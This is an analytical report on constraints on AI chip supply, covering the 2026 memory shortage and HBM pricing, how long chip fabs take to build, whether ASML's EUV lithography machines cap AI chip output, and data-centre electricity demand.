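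Weaker sales of phones and PCs free only a limited amount of memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in consumer shipments would release about 7 percent of all DRAM, which in bits equals nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about 27 percent of that demand. A 10 percent cut would release about 3 percent of all DRAM, which Chiam and colleagues consider too little to change the market much. Sales also tend to fall first for cheap phones, which contain little memory.

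### Why expensive DRAM can hold back HBM

A memory maker deciding what to produce compares the revenue per wafer from each product. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so it has to sell for about three times as much per bit to match DRAM's revenue per wafer, and for somewhat more to cover the cost of stacking.

HBM3E used to sell for four to five times the price of server DDR5, according to TrendForce (2025), so an HBM wafer brought in roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as much revenue as a DDR5 wafer. TrendForce expected HBM3E to sell for only one to two times the DDR5 price by the end of 2026. At that price, an HBM wafer would bring in a third to two-thirds as much as a DDR5 wafer.

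The reversal happened because HBM and ordinary DRAM have different contracts. Makers and buyers set HBM prices once a year, and they began negotiating the 2026 prices while buyers still had more bargaining power. Ordinary DRAM prices then rose sharply quarter by quarter. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of HBM earned less than a wafer of DDR5 for 64-gigabyte server modules.

SK hynix has the highest proportion of HBM in its shipments, and its DRAM revenue rose 38 percent in the second quarter, compared with 63 percent at Samsung and 66 percent at Micron. Hartware's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* attributes SK hynix's smaller price gains to HBM.

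TrendForce still expects HBM's share of wafers to rise in 2026 despite the weaker incentive, but AI companies have to pay more to get additional supply. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise severalfold in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's range for HBM4 as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or about $6,900 to $12,700 for the memory in a 288-gigabyte accelerator. If those prices persuade makers to move more wafers to HBM, ordinary DRAM becomes scarcer and its price rises again, which raises the price HBM must reach to compete for wafers.

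### Long-term contracts and offers to pay for factories

AI and cloud companies have responded by signing supply agreements of three to five years, which cover up to 70 percent of memory makers' capacity, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). Many of these agreements limit price increases. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings apply to nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy, by volume.

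Epoch AI notes reports that major customers offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. These offers will do little for supply in 2027, because memory makers already have plenty of cash and a customer's money would not speed up construction. But the offers could lead to larger expansions in 2028 and later by moving risk to the customer, since SK hynix would have less of its own money at stake if demand collapsed after a line opened.

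### When could the shortage end?

Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027. TrendForce expects them to keep rising, but more slowly, by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027 and by 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two quarters. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the HBM bottleneck was likely to last through 2027. IDC expects the shortage to continue beyond 2027 in some important parts of the market.

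These forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because prices can level off while memory is still scarce. TrendForce's reasons for the slowdown in price increases are that long-term agreements cap prices and that phone and PC makers can hardly pay more, neither of which adds to the supply of memory. TrendForce still forecasts that the average price of ordinary DRAM will be about 45 percent higher in 2027 than in 2026.

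The most pessimistic report, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), cites industry sources who expect near-term supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that shipments will grow in the fourth quarter of 2026. Both could be right if Han's sources mean the memory left over for buyers without long-term agreements.

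When the shortage ends also depends on how memory makers use their new cleanrooms. If HBM prices rise as much as TrendForce expects, memory makers will have good reason to use much of the space for HBM, and the shortage could last longer for phone and PC makers than for AI companies.

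## How long does it take to build a chip factory?

Building a new fab takes two to three years, and ramping up production takes another one to two, TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A fab that TSMC decided to build in late 2026 would probably not reach full output before late 2029.

### The stages

A fab needs a large site with little vibration and reliable supplies of water and power. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, cites estimates that a fab uses five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The company applies for permits while its engineers design the building.

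Builders then put up the shell, fit out the cleanroom and install the utilities, such as power lines, gas pipes and water treatment. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives times in months from Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs:

| Region | Permits and design | Month in which construction starts | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
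| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

The first two stages overlap. American builders break ground in month 14, although permits and design can take until month 20. If they waited for that stage to finish, the project would take 44 months instead of 38.

Next, technicians install the machines. Exyte describes a typical fab as having 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals and other services, or about 100,000 connections in total. Installation can begin in finished parts of the cleanroom while builders work on the rest, provided the machines have arrived.

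Engineers then qualify the process by checking each machine, running test wafers through every step, and adjusting the machines until the chips behave like those from an established fab. Customers test their own designs before they accept chips from the new site.

Installation and qualification together took about ten months at TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which opened in February 2024 and began volume production at the end of that year. They will take at least 15 months at its second Arizona fab, where construction was complete by April 2026 and volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027.

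During the ramp, the fab sells chips from its first machines while technicians install the rest.

Adding 10 to 17 months for installation and qualification to Exyte's figures gives roughly 29 to 36 months from the first permit application to volume production for a new fab in Taiwan, and 48 to 55 months in the United States. The Taiwanese range fits Wei's "two to three years".

### Why published figures differ

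The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives three to five years as the typical time to build a fab, without breaking it down into stages. Wei's two figures add up to the same range, so the report's range may include the ramp-up of production. It would also fit a slow American project if the time is counted only until the first chips.

Wei gave a longer figure, five to seven years, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but he was talking about A14, the generation after N2, and included the years spent developing the process. A company building another N3 fab doesn't have to repeat that work.

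| Source | Time | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte, in Tom's Hardware | 1.6–3.2 years | Permits and design | Finished building |
| VerWey | 1.9 years on average | Construction | First production |
| TSMC, April 2026 | 2–3 years | Building the fab | Start of the ramp |
| TSMC, with the ramp | 3–5 years | Building the fab | Full output |
| Bengio and colleagues | 3–5 years | Not stated | Not stated |
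| TSMC, July 2026 | 5–7 years | Developing a new process | High-volume production |

### Construction times from 1990 to 2020

VerWey looked at 635 fabs built on new sites around the world and found that they took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. The Americas took 736 days and Southeast Asia 781.

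Fab construction in the United States became slower and less common between the 1990s and the 2010s. Companies built 55 new fabs there in the 1990s, taking an average of 665 days each, and 22 in the 2010s, taking an average of 918 days. China built 14 new fabs in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s, when its average was 675 days. Taiwan's average hardly changed, from 610 days in the 1990s to 642 in the 2010s.

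These averages are a poor guide to how long a leading-edge fab takes to build today. They mix large and small fabs using old and new processes, and they leave out expansions of existing sites, which is how TSMC often adds capacity. They also cover only the time until first production, when a fab may have only a fraction of its machines.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses VerWey's data to assume that chip supply takes two years to adjust, with a range of one to four. Two years is reasonable for the first chips from a fab that already has its permits, but it is too short for full output.

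### Five recent projects

The start dates in this table, and Intel's production dates, come from the companies' announcements.

| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab (older processes) | April 2022 | End of 2024 | 2.7 years |
| TSMC Kaohsiung, Taiwan, first fab (N2) | August 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.2 years |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab (5-nanometre family) | April 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.5 years |
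| TSMC Arizona, second fab (N3) | December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 4.7 years |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | September 2022 | 2030 or 2031 (planned in 2025) | 7–9 years |

All five took, or will take, longer than VerWey's average. Kumamoto had the advantage of using processes TSMC had run for years. Futunn, an investment site, calls it a specialty fab in its summary of a 2025 TSMC call. Kaohsiung had to wait for a new process to be ready, so its 3.2 years include that wait as well as construction.

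TSMC seems to be moving faster in Tainan, its main N3 site. In October 2026 it announced another N3 fab there, with production to start only 15 to 20 months later, in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). But companies often announce a fab after work has started, and a new building at an existing site can share its utilities and trained staff.

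### What caused the delays

Building a chip factory takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan, according to Exyte's figures. Eight of those extra months come before construction starts, and 11 come during construction. Permits can account for only part of the eight months, because the stage before construction also includes design.

VerWey argues that American permitting rules slow fabs down, but his data can't show by how much because he measures from the start of construction. Permits needed before then therefore can't explain the 38 percent rise in American construction times.

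Permits still delay construction. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* reports that permits under the Clean Air Act were the main obstacle. Congress has since exempted some fabs from federal environmental assessments. The exemption probably helps only a little, because state and local governments grant most environmental permits, as CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* explains.

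Labour better explains the slow construction. Exyte estimates that a fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 35 million hours, a two-year project needs an average of about 8,500 full-time workers, and a 13-month project needs more than 15,000. Taiwanese crews work around the clock and have enough experience to need fewer detailed drawings. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, few builders in the US have that experience because American companies had not built large fabs for more than 20 years.

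In 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people with the skills to install the machines. It then made up most of the delay and started in the last quarter of 2024. At the second fab, TSMC delayed the planned start of production from 2026 to 2028, but has since moved the date earlier twice, most recently to the third quarter of 2027 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, credits experience gained in Arizona for the faster schedule, but the company also has far more reason to hurry than it did in 2024.

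The evidence on suppliers is mixed. In June 2026 Wei said that TSMC was short of equipment for making advanced chips, and that the equipment makers blamed component shortages (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later TSMC's chief financial officer told investors that he saw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans, because it prepares capacity with its suppliers well in advance. Both statements can be true if the plans already allow for slow deliveries.

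Weak demand caused the longest delay in the table, at Intel's Ohio site. Intel planned to start production there in 2025, but in February 2025 it postponed the start to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to match the start of production to demand and spend carefully. No permit or labour problem at the other four sites caused a delay close to five years. TSMC's schedules also depend on demand. When Wei announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona in July 2026, he gave no dates and said the timing would depend on the market.

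### From blank wafer to finished chip

Even a finished fab takes months to turn a blank wafer into chips. As a rule of thumb, each lithography layer takes a day to a day and a half, including deposition, etching and cleaning. A leading-edge chip with about 80 layers therefore takes 80 to 120 days, before packaging and final testing.

A wafer spends much of this time waiting for a machine, and the wait gets longer as the fab gets busier. In a simple queueing model, the average wait is proportional to

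*u / (1 − u)*

where *u* is the share of the time that a machine is busy. This is 4 when machines are busy 80 percent of the time, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. Squeezing the last few wafers out of a full fab therefore delays all the others.

The long cycle also slows improvements in yield. When engineers find the source of a defect and change a step, they may have to wait three months or more to see the effect on finished chips. They can get some answers sooner by testing unfinished wafers or running only part of the process.

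Yield and wafer output rise together during a ramp. In this invented example, each wafer holds 60 large dies and the defects land at random:

| Stage of the ramp | Wafers per month | Defects per wafer | Yield | Good dies per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5,000 | 60 | 37% | 110,000 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 30 | 61% | 546,000 |
| Full output | 30,000 | 15 | 78% | 1.4 million |

The fab processes six times as many wafers at the end as at the beginning, but makes almost 13 times as many good dies.

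N2 is a recent example of how slowly a ramp begins. TSMC started volume production in the last quarter of 2025, but N2 brought in no measurable share of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 3 percent in the second, compared with 30 percent for N3. The ramp began slowly even though TSMC says yield improved faster than it had for N3, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). A new fab that copies an established process should have an easier ramp, since engineers have already removed many causes of defects.

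### Lead time and growth rate

Lead time determines when the first extra chips arrive. How fast output grows after that depends on how many fabs companies start each year. If *L* is the lead time in years,

*capacity added in year t = capacity started in year t − L*

Suppose a company has 20 fabs and no others under way. It starts building four a year, beginning in year 0, and each takes four years to reach full output. It could improve on this by shortening the lead time to three years or by starting eight fabs a year:

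| Fabs at full output | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four starts a year, four-year lead time | 20 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| Four starts a year, three-year lead time | 24 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Eight starts a year, four-year lead time | 20 | 28 | 44 | 60 |

With the shorter lead time, the company gets its new fabs a year earlier and stays four fabs ahead of the original plan, but it still adds only four a year. If it instead starts twice as many fabs, it has no extra fabs in year 3, but by year 8 it has 16 more than it would with the shorter lead time.

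The two are connected when workers are scarce:

*fabs under construction = fabs started per year × years each takes to build*

If there are enough crews to work on 20 sites at a time, companies can finish eight fabs a year when each takes two and a half years to build, and ten a year when each takes two. When crews are the limit, faster construction therefore raises the growth rate as well, but faster qualification does not, because it doesn't free any builders.

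A company could also shorten the lead time by putting up an empty shell and ordering the machines once demand was clear, at the risk of leaving the building unused. The structure costs $4 billion to $6 billion, out of the more than $20 billion that Exyte gives for a leading-edge fab. TSMC plans to close two old fabs that use smaller wafers and reuse the space to support leading-edge production. 张 reports that TSMC is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk.

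### How many fabs TSMC is building

TSMC was building 18 or 19 fabs at once in September 2026, 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) takes these numbers from a talk by Jeffrey Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, and says the total is four to five times the company's usual number. Hou said this was still not enough to meet demand, according to Newtalk新聞's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026).

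Reports of TSMC's October call differ on how much the company is building. 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026) reports nearly 20 fabs, while 张 reports nearly 25 projects. But 张 also lists 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six overseas, which makes 18 or 19, so the higher figure may include projects other than new fabs.

If each fab takes two and a half years to build, TSMC would finish seven or eight a year by building 19 at once, compared with its usual pace of fewer than two. The number of new wafer fabs will be lower, because the 19 include packaging plants. TSMC has also described the 13 Taiwanese fabs as a programme for "the next several years", so it may not have started all of them.

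Workers and machines are both in short supply for a programme of this size. AsiaAI.FYI reports that by July 2026, TSMC's forecast of its equipment needs for the year had risen to 1.9 times its original estimate from the end of 2025.

Four of the new fabs will make N3 wafers, which AI chips need most urgently:

| N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | First half of 2027 |
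| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC has not disclosed how large the four new factories will be. If each adds 30,000 wafers a month, together they would raise N3 capacity from about 180,000 wafers a month to 300,000. If all four reached full output by the end of 2029, N3 capacity would have grown by about 19 percent a year over three years, not counting any further conversion of 5-nanometre lines.

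## Do lithography machines set a ceiling on AI chip output?

Patel calculated in March 2026 that the world's EUV machines could, in 2030, print enough chips to fill about 200 gigawatts of AI data centres a year. That is ten times the capacity he expected American data centres to add in 2026, but it assumes that the machines make only AI chips. He expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029, because only ASML makes them and it can't quickly make many more.

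### How an EUV machine works

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

To produce EUV light, the machine releases tiny droplets of molten tin and hits each one with three laser pulses. The first two spread the droplet into the right shape. The third heats it until it gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects.

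Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of extremely thin layers, usually of molybdenum and silicon, and a flaw in the layers or in the mirror's curve spoils the pattern. The mask is also a mirror, and light reflects off it onto more mirrors that shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer.

The machine prints a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. One stage holds the mask and another holds the wafer, and they move in opposite directions while the light scans across. The wafer stage then moves to the next rectangle, and the machine repeats the scan dozens of times per wafer. Patel says the stages accelerate at about nine times the acceleration of gravity. Each layer has to line up with the one beneath to within about 3 nanometres, so each moving part has to be accurate to less than 1 nanometre.

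### Why ASML can't quickly make more

Cymer, an ASML company in San Diego, makes the lithography machine's light source. The mask stage comes from Connecticut and the wafer stage from Europe. Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the most important mirrors. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart and sends it to the customer on several planes. Reassembly and testing at the fab take many more months.

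The mirrors are especially hard to make in larger numbers. Patel counts about 18 in each machine, so building 65 machines a year takes roughly 1,200 mirrors. That is too few for mass production, and he describes the work as artisanal. He guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people doing it, all highly specialized, and new staff need long training.

Optics can limit the supply of lithography machines. ASML expects to ship almost the last of its 3600D machines, an older model, in 2026 because it will have used up the Zeiss optics that fit them, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

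New kinds of lithography machine also take many years to reach volume use. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s, but Patel says it took another five to seven years before fabs could use it for mass production. The early machines were too inaccurate and unreliable.

ASML's newest type of machine, High-NA EUV, is taking even longer to come into wide use. Its optics gather light from a wider range of angles, which allows finer patterns. The programme began more than ten years ago. ASML (2026) said in October that Intel was using the machines in production, and that Samsung would start in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. Nearly all EUV machines in fabs today are the standard type, called low-NA.

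### Patel's calculation

Patel starts with the number of wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, then counts the EUV passes. Each pass exposes a whole wafer once. An N3 wafer has about 70 lithography layers, 20 of which need EUV.

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 1.1 million |
| 5-nanometre family and DRAM | 6,000 and 170,000 | About 0.9 million |
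| Total | 231,000 | About 2 million |

Patel doesn't give the number of passes for the second row separately, but his total implies about five per wafer.

He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

*75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year*

*2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt*

Patel rounds this to 3.5. The machines would cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for a gigawatt of data centre. If ASML doubled its prices, the cost of a gigawatt would rise by only about 2 percent, so AI companies could easily afford to pay more for faster delivery. But even with more money, ASML's suppliers couldn't train mirror makers in a few months.

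Patel estimates that 250 to 300 lithography machines already exist, and expects ASML to make 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more each year until it makes 100 in 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of 2030, enough to produce 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

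On these figures, the number of machines grows by about 20 percent a year and takes almost four years to double. The computing power of AI chips sold has been doubling every nine months. That computing power can keep growing faster than the number of machines only if AI chips get a larger share of the machines' time, the machines get faster, or designers get more computing power from each wafer.

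### Is 75 wafers an hour realistic?

ASML rates its current machine at 230 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure. If all 700 machines ran at that speed, the ceiling would be over 600 gigawatts.

Fabs get less than the rated speed partly because the rating assumes a standard amount of light, while the finest patterns often need more and so take longer to expose. Many of the machines in use are also older, slower models.

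TSMC's output provides a rough check on machine throughput. At the end of 2025, the company shipped about 325,000 wafers a month from its 3- and 5-nanometre families. If each wafer needed 20 EUV passes, that would be 78 million passes a year. At 75 wafers an hour per machine, TSMC would need about 130 machines, or roughly half of the world's stock at the time. That is plausible, since Intel, Samsung and the memory makers also own EUV machines. At 230 wafers an hour, TSMC would need only 43, and it would be hard to explain why it is short of machines.

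The check probably overstates the number of passes, because the 5-nanometre family needs fewer than N3 does. Even so, Patel's figure looks much closer to what fabs achieve than ASML's rating does.

### How many machines ASML plans to make

ASML raised its plans several times in 2026. The table shows low-NA EUV machines per year:

| Estimate | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March | 70 | 80 | Not given |
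| ASML, April | At least 60 | At least 80 | Not given |
| ASML, July | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, under study |
| ASML, October | About 65 | About 85 | More than 110, under study |

In March, Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would let ASML make only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. Four months later, the company was studying an output of 110 in 2028. It said in its *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that it could reach that number in its existing cleanrooms by making better use of them. Patel's estimate was probably too low, although ASML still has to get the parts.

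Demand rose faster than ASML's plans. In July the company said that making 85 machines for 2027 balanced what customers wanted against what it was asking of its suppliers. Customers had booked almost all of that capacity and were starting to make down payments, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) also reports that some customers were asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

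ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). But the extra factory space won't help much unless Zeiss and the other suppliers expand as well.

### Faster machines and upgrades

Patel left improvements in speed out of his calculation to keep it simple, but they are large enough to matter. A brighter light source shortens each exposure. ASML (2026) has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, about twice the 500 watts Patel gives for existing ones, and expects it to allow a rated speed of 330 wafers an hour by 2031. A model rated at 260 wafers an hour will arrive in small numbers in 2027 and larger numbers from 2028.

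The machines ASML ships are getting faster on average. ASML says its 2027 deliveries will add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than its 2026 deliveries, with only 30 percent more machines, so the average new machine will be about 12 percent faster. ASML expected a similar change in 2025, when it planned to supply about 30 percent more EUV capacity than in 2024 with about the same number of machines, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

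ASML can also upgrade machines already in fabs, which is the quickest way to add capacity because it needs no new cleanroom space. ASML recently raised the speed of its current model from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, or about 5 percent. The same gain across 300 machines would add as much capacity as 15 new ones, almost a quarter of ASML's output in 2026. Its revenue from service and upgrades is set to grow by about half in 2026, and the company is developing more upgrades.

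### How the ceiling moves

The ceiling depends on four numbers:

*gigawatts a year = machines × passes per machine × AI's share ÷ passes per gigawatt*

The next table shows the effect of changing Patel's assumptions one at a time and then all together. It starts from 207 gigawatts because it uses 3.4 machines per gigawatt without rounding up. The last column gives computing power as the gigawatts of Rubin chips needed to provide it.

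| Change | Gigawatts a year | Computing power, in gigawatts of Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | 207 |
| Leave out machines delivered during 2030 | 177 | 177 |
| ASML makes 65, 85 and 110 machines in 2026–28, then 110 a year | 223 | 223 |
| Machines are 20 percent faster on average | 248 | 248 |
| A gigawatt needs 2.5 million passes | 166 | 166 |
| Half of the machines' time goes to AI | 103 | 103 |
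| Each wafer provides twice the computing power and draws the same electricity | 207 | 414 |
| All six changes | 92 | 183 |

Patel counts machines that ASML delivers in 2030 as if they worked for the whole year. Reassembling them takes months, so most would add little chip output before 2031.

The assumption that machines will be 20 percent faster on average is moderate. If all machines delivered from 2027 were 30 percent faster than the existing ones, average speed would rise by about 17 percent, and upgrades could supply the rest.

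The number of EUV passes per gigawatt could rise because DRAM makers are using EUV for more layers. ASML says one EUV exposure often costs them less than the several DUV exposures it replaces. If the average for DRAM and 5-nanometre wafers rose from five passes to eight, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 million passes.

AI's share is the most important of these assumptions and the hardest to predict. Even a share of half would be a big change from 2026, when AI chips probably used about 30 percent of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers and HBM used 22 percent of DRAM wafers. Patel's assumption of 100 percent would leave no new processors or memory for phones and PCs, unless fabs made them without EUV.

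With all six changes, the ceiling is 92 gigawatts a year, or 183 in Rubin's terms. That is still well above current output, so EUV machines don't rule out rapid growth before 2030. But going from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030 means growing about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold recently. If other products keep half the machines' time, AI computing power would probably have to grow more slowly than it does now, unless designers more than double what they get from each wafer.

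### Making chips without EUV

Fabs can print fine patterns with DUV machines by splitting one layer across several exposures, a method called multi-patterning. Chinese fabs use it to make 7-nanometre chips. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers have outlined a way to go below 3 nanometres with DUV, though turning the outline into a working production line would take much more work.

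Patel's interviewer asked why AI companies couldn't go back to 7-nanometre chips if EUV machines ran short. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 does about a third as many 16-bit calculations a second as the newer B100. Part of that difference comes from better design, which Nvidia could apply to a new 7-nanometre chip, so using the older process might reduce performance per wafer by only about half.

Patel replied that raw calculation speed is a poor guide, because large AI models run on many chips at once. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, for example, divided its model among 160 GPUs. Data moves much more slowly between chips than within one:

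| Path | Approximate speed |
|---|---|
| Within a chip | Tens of terabytes a second or more |
| Between chips in a rack | 1 terabyte a second |
| Between racks | 0.1 terabytes a second |

A 7-nanometre die has less computing power, so a model has to run on more dies, and more of its data has to travel over the slow connections. Patel says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some Chinese models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips (the H100's generation), although they do only two or three times as many calculations a second.

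This example supports only part of his argument. Hopper and Blackwell use the same process family, as Patel points out, so the 20-fold difference has to come from networking, memory and design. Nvidia could build some of those improvements into a 7-nanometre chip and join more dies in one package, as Huawei has done. Patel accepts this but says some of Rubin's features wouldn't be possible on the older process. He thinks AI companies might still use 7-nanometre chips if they became desperate enough for computing power.

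Moving the main processors to 7 nanometres would eliminate just over half of the EUV passes needed for Patel's gigawatt. Most of the rest are for memory, and DRAM makers would have to return to multi-patterning to eliminate those. New production lines would also need more DUV machines, which are scarce too. ASML plans to increase output of its most advanced type of DUV machine from about 130 in 2026 to 170 in 2027 and possibly 220 in 2028. Its October warning about supply wasn't limited to EUV.

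The most practical version of the idea is to use existing 7-nanometre lines. That could add some computing power fairly soon, but the chips would use more electricity for the same work.

### High-NA and other light sources

High-NA machines could reduce the number of exposures. ASML says customers have reported that, for some layers, one High-NA mask can replace three ordinary EUV masks and cut the number of process steps from about 100 to 10. But TSMC is waiting until around 2030 to use High-NA, so it will have little effect on AI chips before then.

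Two American start-ups, xLight and Substrate, want to produce the light with particle accelerators. xLight wants to replace the tin source in EUV machines, which could make them faster, but they would still need Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's stages. Substrate is developing its own X-ray lithography machine, which would avoid ASML altogether. If either technology takes as long as EUV did to go from a working machine to mass production, it won't matter much until the 2030s. The same is true of China's EUV programme, which Patel expects to have working machines by 2030 but not to make many of them.

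### Fabs waiting for machines

TSMC already says it can't get enough machines. At a ceremony for its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei told customers he had no more wafers to give them and joked that he had invited the equipment makers because "they did not give us enough tools". He picked out the heads of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience and told customers to pressure them instead of TSMC, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026).

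Wei has an interest in blaming his suppliers, since customers are blaming him. But ASML's own October statement supports him, and so does a rough calculation. An N3 fab that processes 30,000 wafers a month needs about 12 EUV machines at Patel's rate:

*30,000 × 12 months × 20 passes ÷ 590,000 ≈ 12*

TSMC's construction programme could finish seven or eight fabs a year. If all of them were of this kind, they would need about 90 machines a year, more than ASML plans to make for all its customers in 2027. The real number is lower because the programme includes packaging plants, but memory makers compete for the same machines. They accounted for 49 percent of ASML's sales of new systems in the second quarter of 2026.

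However, more machines wouldn't be enough without more fabs. Making 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year would take about 920,000 N3 wafers a month, roughly five times TSMC's N3 capacity at the end of 2026. Newer processes such as N2 could supply part of this, but they need cleanrooms too.

Applied Materials makes machines that deposit thin films, among other equipment, and Lam Research makes etching and deposition machines. A new fab can't start until it has these as well, so a late delivery from any of the three companies can leave finished cleanrooms idle. TechSpot reports that Applied is working through a backlog of orders but doesn't say how large it is.

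The shortages arose partly because TSMC nearly doubled its equipment forecast for 2026 so quickly. The forecast was already 1.5 times the original by the first quarter, according to AsiaAI.FYI. A supplier that had ordered parts for the original forecast would have had little time to react.

Shortages of etching and deposition machines will probably end sooner than the shortage of EUV machines, which only one company makes. Applied, Lam and Japan's Tokyo Electron compete to sell much of the etching and deposition equipment, so a chipmaker can sometimes switch suppliers. Switching still takes time because engineers have to requalify the process on the new machine.

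## Is electricity a tighter limit than chips?

Fabs need electricity to make AI chips, and data centres need far more of it to run them. In 2026 a lack of electricity delayed individual data centres, but chips were the tighter limit on total AI computing capacity. Electricity could become the tighter limit by 2030 if chip output grows as fast as EUV machines allow.

### How much power data centres need

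All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run, close to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling.

Most forecasts of power demand cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, puts worldwide demand at 104 gigawatts in 2025, 132 in 2026 and 290 in 2030. Analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs put US demand at 31 gigawatts in 2025, 41 in 2026 and 66 in 2027. By these estimates, demand grew by 28 gigawatts worldwide in 2026 and by 10 in the United States.

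In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), writing for Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, expect about twice as much American growth, with 21 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, rising to 84 gigawatts a year by 2030. They may be counting a data centre's full capacity as soon as it is ready, even though its demand rises gradually as the owner installs servers.

Even current consumption is uncertain. Gartner estimates that the world's data centres used 447 terawatt-hours in 2025. McCarthy, citing the Energy Institute, an industry body, reports that American data centres alone used nearly 313 terawatt-hours, almost 40 percent of the world total. That share implies a world total of about 780 terawatt-hours.

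Each gigawatt of servers needs more than a gigawatt of power plants. Patel adds 20 to 30 percent for cooling and electrical losses. He also says that turbines run at about 90 percent of their rated output, and that PJM, a grid operator covering much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wants about 20 percent of spare capacity. With the middle of his first range, the calculation is:

*1 gigawatt of servers × 1.25 ÷ 0.9 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7 gigawatts of power plants*

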